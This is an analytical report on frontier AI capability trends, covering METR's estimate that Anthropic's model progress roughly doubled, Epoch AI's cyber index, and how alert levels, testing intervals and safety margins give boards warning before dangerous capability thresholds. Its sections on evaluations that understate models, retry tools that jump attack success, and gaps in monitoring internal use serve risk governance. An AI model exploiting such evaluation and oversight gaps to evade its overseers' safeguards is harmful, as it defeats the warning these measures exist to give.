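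These tests mostly measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. There was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no test of this skill that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

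There was less room for this effect in curl, a widely used piece of software that several AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that weren't real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

The index also doesn't settle whether this was a level shift or the start of faster progress. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two days before Epoch AI's analysis, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, the success rate rose from 29.2% to 36.7% in two months. That looks more like ordinary progress after a jump than like another jump. But GPT-5.5 was above the old trend line too, so progress across the industry may also have sped up. For a board worried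 about misuse, it was less urgent to know which of these had happened, because a level shift of 7 months is dangerous even if progress doesn't speed up afterwards.

### METR's criticism of the risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are safe enough to use, and invites METR to review the part on automated research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February report, which concluded there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully. METR asked for leading indicators that would change earlier than the staff's views about whether a model could replace them.

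METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the report, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The August report dealt with acceleration directly, but the public version was more reassuring than the private one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In public, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

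METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. Readers therefore learned much less from a statement that the company was below the threshold than they would have from the estimate and its range.

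### METR's estimate in November

For its main assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

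The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

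Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in slope afterwards. The scores of unreleased models, which METR could use, no longer fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

Part of that 1.9 still comes from the one-off jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the scores quite well. A rough calculation gives a similar result. METR's recent line rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If 5.8 of the 29 points came from a single jump, about 23 remain, which is one and a half times the old rate. On this reading, Anthropic's scores jumped once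 and also began rising faster, so extending the 1.9 into the future would count the jump as if it happened every year.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This surprised them, and they moved their forecasts earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had worked on such forecasts, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

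Outsiders will find the 80% figure hard to judge because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic's directors can presumably see that evidence, so they have a better basis for judging the figure than almost anyone else.

### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

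By July, Anthropic had reworded its threshold. According to Cotra's summary, the company must now observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Staff were by then informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as fast, above the tenfold uplift that Cotra's model requires.

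In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements don't conflict, since the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects Anthropic's forecast for its research as a whole.

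The word "expect" partly solves the timing problem that Anthropic had identified in April. Observing doubled progress takes several new models, and by then the models causing the acceleration may have been at work for months. A company can form an expectation sooner, but an expectation is harder to check, and a company under commercial pressure could choose to expect less than its evidence supports.

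### Did reinforcement learning simply reach Anthropic later?

nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the bend, based on the separate speed-ups at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's, because agents weren't good enough then. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, the same technique could have caused Anthropic's when the company adopted it at full scale.

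On this account, each company sped up once. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, which would have made it four times as fast as at the start. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before it sped up, so it was also faster afterwards, which was enough for it to catch up and take over the frontier.

The explanation fits the date well, since the acceleration began before Mythos Preview existed, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, but the evidence for that judgement isn't public. AI could also have become the main cause during 2026, as the first gains from reinforcement learning ran out, and this might not have changed the slope on the chart.

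If reinforcement learning caused a single change in slope, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope and perhaps flatten once the company has used up the easiest gains. If AI is instead speeding up the research that produces better AI, the line should bend upwards again. Either way, progress would be faster than before, so a board planning for the next few months would need to shorten its schedule.

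### From first signal to formal recognition

The table shows what directors could reasonably have concluded at each date.

| Date (2026) | New information | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview in internal use | Early signs in training point to a very strong model, but its place on the trend is unknown |
| 7 April | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | The best score has jumped; the next frontier model has to show whether the rate has changed |
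| 16 April | Opus 4.7 near the old line | The jump hasn't reached every model, though this one came too early to rule out a slope change |
| 11 June | Epoch AI's cyber index | The ability to exploit flaws has arrived months early, even if general progress hasn't sped up |
| August | Private estimate just below 2 | The company may already have crossed the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's estimate of about 2 | A single step no longer explains the record, but the new rate and its cause are uncertain |
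| 10 November | Anthropic's determination | The threshold is met on expected progress |

Formal recognition came seven months after the published signal in April and eight and a half months after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks they may have, recognition came almost four months after the crossing. The April signal would still have come about three months before the crossing, but nobody could tell then whether it marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

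## How much warning a rising trend can give a board

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, seven months after a bend first appeared in its published scores. Some of the delay came from doubt about the trend. The rest came from steps every company has to take, such as running tests and reporting the results, and a company can add up in advance how long those steps take. A rising score gives a board enough warning only if the score takes longer to reach the danger level than the company takes to respond.

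### From an alert to working safeguards

A company can set an alert level, a test result at which staff must inform the board. The time between its models passing the alert level and passing the capability threshold is the most warning the trend can give, but directors can use only part of it:

usable warning = time from alert to threshold − wait for the next evaluation − testing time − wait for a board meeting − time to put safeguards in place

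A negative result means the models become dangerous before the safeguards work. The first three delays come before the board gets the news, and the last comes between the board's decision and its effect.

It is hard to shorten testing without risking results that don't apply to the finished model. Trials with human participants and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It then used automated tests to check that the snapshot's biological abilities were comparable to the finished model's. This check matters because an early checkpoint had been much weaker at cyber tasks.

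### A 50-step attack

This example uses invented numbers. An attack takes 50 equally hard steps, and one error ends the attempt. The chance of an error on each step, e, halves every six months as new models arrive. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so the chance of completing the attack is (1 − e)^50. The same multiplication makes exact-match scores jump. The company's capability threshold is a 50% chance of completing the attack.

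| Months | Error per step | Average steps completed | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3 | 0.00006% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 6.3% | 14 | 4% |
| 18 | 3.1% | 25 | 20% |
| 24 | 1.6% | 34 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 41 | 68% |

If the company sets its alert at 5% of attacks completed, the alert goes off when the error per step is 5.8%. The models pass the threshold about 12.5 months later, when the error reaches 1.4%. An alert set at an error of 25% per step gives about 25 months of warning. When that alert goes off, the measured task score is still zero, because the model completes fewer than one attack in a million.

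In general, if h is the time the error takes to halve,

time from alert to threshold = h × log₂(error at the alert / error at the threshold)

The warning time is proportional to h, the time the error takes to halve. If h is three months instead of six, the two alerts give about 6 and 12.5 months of warning.

A longer task increases the warning from an alert on step error but barely changes the warning from an alert on the task score. With 500 steps instead of 50, the alert on step error gives about 45 months of warning, while the score still takes between 12 and 13 months to climb from 5% to 50%.

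Staff could also easily miss the 5% alert. In a test with ten attempts, like the AI Security Institute's, a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. By contrast, 100 attempts at single steps would let a tester measure a 25% error rate to within about 9 percentage points.

### Delays and an early release

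Suppose the company tests its models every three months and the board meets every three months. The wait for the next test then averages a month and a half, as does the wait for the next meeting. Testing and writing the report take another month, and new safeguards take four. The total delay averages eight months, or 11 if a model passes the alert level just after a test and the report is finished just after a meeting.

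A single release may also arrive ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in cyber capabilities. In the example, a release that far ahead cuts the time to the threshold by seven months. If the trend is twice as fast, the same jump in capability cuts it by three and a half months. The table shows all four cases, in months.

| Case | 5% alert: time to threshold | 5% alert: usable | Step alert: time to threshold | Step alert: usable |
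|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error halves every 6 months | 12.5 | 4.5 | 25 | 17 |
| Same, with an early release | 5.5 | −2.5 | 18 | 10 |
| Error halves every 3 months | 6.2 | −1.8 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Same, with an early release | 2.7 | −5.3 | 9 | 1 |

The 5% alert is useful only if progress stays slow and no release jumps ahead. On the slower trend, the alert would give the board a month and a half of usable warning if a release jumped ahead by 3 months, the low end of Epoch AI's range. With a jump of 13 months, the high end, the alert would come more than eight months late.

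An early release can also delay the alert. Suppose the company releases a model every four months, and the current one completes just under 5% of attacks. If the next model is seven months ahead of trend, it would bring 11 months of progress at once and complete about 44% of attacks. The alert would go off only a month and a half before the threshold, even if staff tested the model on its first day.

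The faster trend in the table is plausible. If the error per step halved every 3.6 months, in line with the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, the 5% alert would give 7.5 months of warning, slightly less than the delays. The alert on step error would leave about seven months to spare.

A company can also work backwards from its delays to choose an alert level. With eight months of delays and an error that halves every six months, the alert has to go off by the time the model completes 17% of attacks. If the company also allows for a release seven months early, the alert has to go off at 1.7%. A model at that level would fail every attempt in a ten-attempt test 84% of the time, so the company would have to measure something other than completed attacks.

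### If the metric creates the jump

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the steep rise in completed attacks reflects steady improvement in the steps, and scoring each step gives the board an extra year of warning in the example. This takes little extra work, since staff can often re-mark recorded attempts. The directors should ask to see the step results, how fast they are improving and the date when the trend would reach the threshold. Staff should recalculate that date whenever the rate changes.

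The extra year of warning depends on measuring the right component. If 49 of the steps improved as in the table, but models succeeded only 1% of the time at the remaining one, such as getting past a particular defence, a model would complete fewer than 0.5% of attacks after 24 months. Its average error over all 50 steps would be about 3.5%, and the formula would wrongly predict a success rate of 17% from that average. If the next model did the remaining step as well as the others, the success rate would jump to 46%.

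An average would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, then given the board no sign of the jump. Staff could have avoided both errors by testing the hardest step separately, enough times to detect a 1% success rate. A gradual rise in that rate would have given warning, but finer scoring could not have helped if the rate had gone from 1% to 98% in one release.

### If the jump is real

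When an ability forms suddenly, the trend in its score gives no warning. The score reaches the alert level and the threshold at the same time, so the delays in the example leave the company without adequate safeguards for eight months. More frequent tests can't provide warning, but they do shorten the time staff unknowingly use a dangerous model.

A precursor might give some warning. In Howe's small networks, the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. If the same held for a frontier model, and an ability formed on day 80 of a training run, the alarm would go off around day 67, giving about 13 days' warning. Staff who applied Howe's interval would expect the ability to appear between day 75 and day 92.

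Thirteen days is about a seventh of the time between quarterly board meetings. The same alarm would give 90 days' notice only if the ability took about 570 days of training to appear. But 13 days is plenty of time to pause a training run if someone already has the authority. The board therefore has to decide beforehand who can stop a run, and what evidence would justify stopping or restarting it. Howe advises recalibrating the alarm after any change in training methods that could alter the timing, which at a frontier company could mean before every large run.

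In August 2026, OpenAI had to respond within days. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes the previous few days' tests of an unreleased model, Astra. The night before publication, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

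OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. By then the model might already have had the ability, so the tests gave no clear warning before the model reached the threshold. The tests did come before its release, and OpenAI had published the first version of its framework in 2023, so staff did not have to define a danger level at short notice. In biology, OpenAI had described extra safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the threshold.

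Safeguards prepared in advance help whichever view is right. In the example, they cut four months from the delays. With the 5% alert, the slower trend and an early release, the company would have a month and a half to spare instead of being two and a half months late. But a company may pay for protections against a danger that comes years later or takes a different form. That is a stronger reason to hold back on specialised safeguards than on general ones, such as isolated test environments and tight control over who can copy a model.

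### Testing intervals

Companies can schedule tests by the calendar or by the amount of computing used in training. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. The company decided three months was too short because teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

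Its new rule called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later stages of training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four. The compute threshold therefore triggers assessments sooner when progress speeds up, while the six-month interval stays fixed. That interval was still useful because later training can improve a model a great deal while adding little to total compute.

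In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company now promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model introduced just after that date could be in use for almost seven months before a report covers it.

Two other rules shorten that wait. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful goals of its own. That determination may come some time after staff start using the model, and the rule for internal models doesn't cover a jump in cyber or biological abilities alone.

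The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's development at trigger points they choose, which can be dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. They must do a full assessment before the model goes on sale in the EU. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a stronger model is less than a month away.

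OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company applies the code, gives two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Neither would reliably catch an ability that forms unnoticed halfway through training. OpenAI sometimes tests earlier, as it did with Astra, but a board that wants tests during training should ask for a schedule.

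### Safety margins and early alert levels

Anthropic's first policy also included a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it had tested and a capability threshold. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, that buffer lasts almost ten months, which covers the eight months of delays in the example. If the pace of progress doubled, it would last about five months. The buffer would also have been too small to cover the 14- to 66-fold gaps between models in the 2022 examples of emergence on MMLU.

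Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support a precise buffer. Its tests in one area had not established that buffer, and it had relied on rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal as long as "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its confidence therefore depended on progress being smooth, at least for the time being.

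The EU code does not set a number either. The European Commission requires an "appropriate" margin that allows for improvements after the test, tests that understate a model's ability, and people getting around safeguards. Companies must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that recorded its forecasts and compared them with later results could use the typical error to set the margin.

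Companies that follow the code must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. This estimate is close to the time from alert to threshold in the formula, and directors could ask for it at every meeting. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it has to act before going further. That duty works well for a steady trend but offers little protection against a jump that nobody could foresee, when the company has only its margin to rely on.

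OpenAI builds its margin into its standard of evidence. It treats the best performance its testers have got from a model as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This approach needs no forecast, so it can work even for a sudden jump. But once models score near a test's maximum, the company can't use that test to rule out dangerous capabilities. As models improve, it has to build harder tests, treat every new model as dangerous or quietly accept weaker evidence.

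The second version of Google DeepMind's framework included "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, meant to flag a critical level of capability before a model reached it. In the first version, the company had said it would pause further development or release, or take other measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached the evaluation threshold before safeguards were ready. The aim was to make sure that no model reached the critical level unprotected.

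The current (April 2026) version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safeguards before models reach critical levels. Tracked levels give a board time only if models pass through them slowly. A release that contains 11 months of progress, like the one in the example, could pass a tracked level and a critical level at once.

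Anthropic has no such lower level for automated research, though its current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. Under an older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would promptly take other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

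### Internal use and the board's role

A model can do harm before its release if staff use it on the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this by requiring adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. A warning about Critical capability is therefore useful only if it comes during training or very soon afterwards.

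For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours before wide internal use of a model, Mythos Preview, to check whether it might damage the company's internal systems. The model passed, but the review tested its behavior rather than its capabilities, so it couldn't replace tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model.

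Directors often learn of a decision after executives have made it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and then promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need the board's approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If there is an outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may also come after the decision.

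This arrangement avoids the wait for a board meeting, but the people who want to release a model also decide whether an alert is serious. The EU code offers a partial remedy. A company can comply by making a board committee responsible for oversight and having an executive who doesn't run research or products monitor the risks. If that executive could report an alert directly to the committee, directors would hear about it before management had decided how to respond.

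### Abilities that nobody tests

An alert can go off only for an ability that someone measures, whether the ability develops gradually or suddenly. The European Commission's chapter therefore calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour as well as running fixed tests. This can reveal a new ability, but the first result can't show how fast the ability is growing because there are no earlier scores to compare it with.

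A trend in one kind of task is also a poor guide to another. In January 2026 METR noted that time horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen had been 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Scores on related tests can even move in opposite directions. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on several biology tests. But it did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can get around the screening of DNA orders, so a board that saw only that result might have thought the risk was falling.

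### Floors and ceilings in months

If a model's score is uncertain, so is the time left before the trend reaches a given level. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That range spans three and a half doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, this is more than a year of progress, longer than all the delays in the example.

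This interval is so wide partly because there are too few hard tasks, and that shortage is an even bigger problem for abilities that matter only if they are very reliable. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

The highest achievable score on a test may also be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but its developers told Epoch AI that this is possible for only about 60% to 70% of the flaws. A model that scored 60% would therefore have little or no room to improve, though it would appear to have plenty. If the board had set its alert at 70%, it might never go off.

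### Better tools for an existing model

A company can also lose its warning time without any further training. In the 50-step example, a model with an error of 25% per step almost never completes the attack. Suppose someone builds a tool that detects each failure and lets the model retry, with up to three attempts per step. If failures do no harm and the attempts are independent, the error per step falls to 1.6% and the model completes 46% of attacks, so the tool would bring almost two years of progress in a day.

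Real retries would probably help less. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so a model that fails a step once will often fail it again. A failed step may also alert the network's defenders. But a tool that only halved the error would still shorten the warning by six months, and it would immediately bring a model that completed 25% of attacks to the 50% threshold.

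Under the EU code, more computing power for each answer and access to new tools are both grounds for updating a model's risk assessment. The company can plan for the tools it builds itself, but it may learn about tools built by others only after they are in use. It can reduce the chance of surprise by giving its testers generous budgets and the best tools available, and by retesting older models as tools improve. If the model's parameters are already public, a bad result comes too late for the company to withdraw the model or restrict who uses it.
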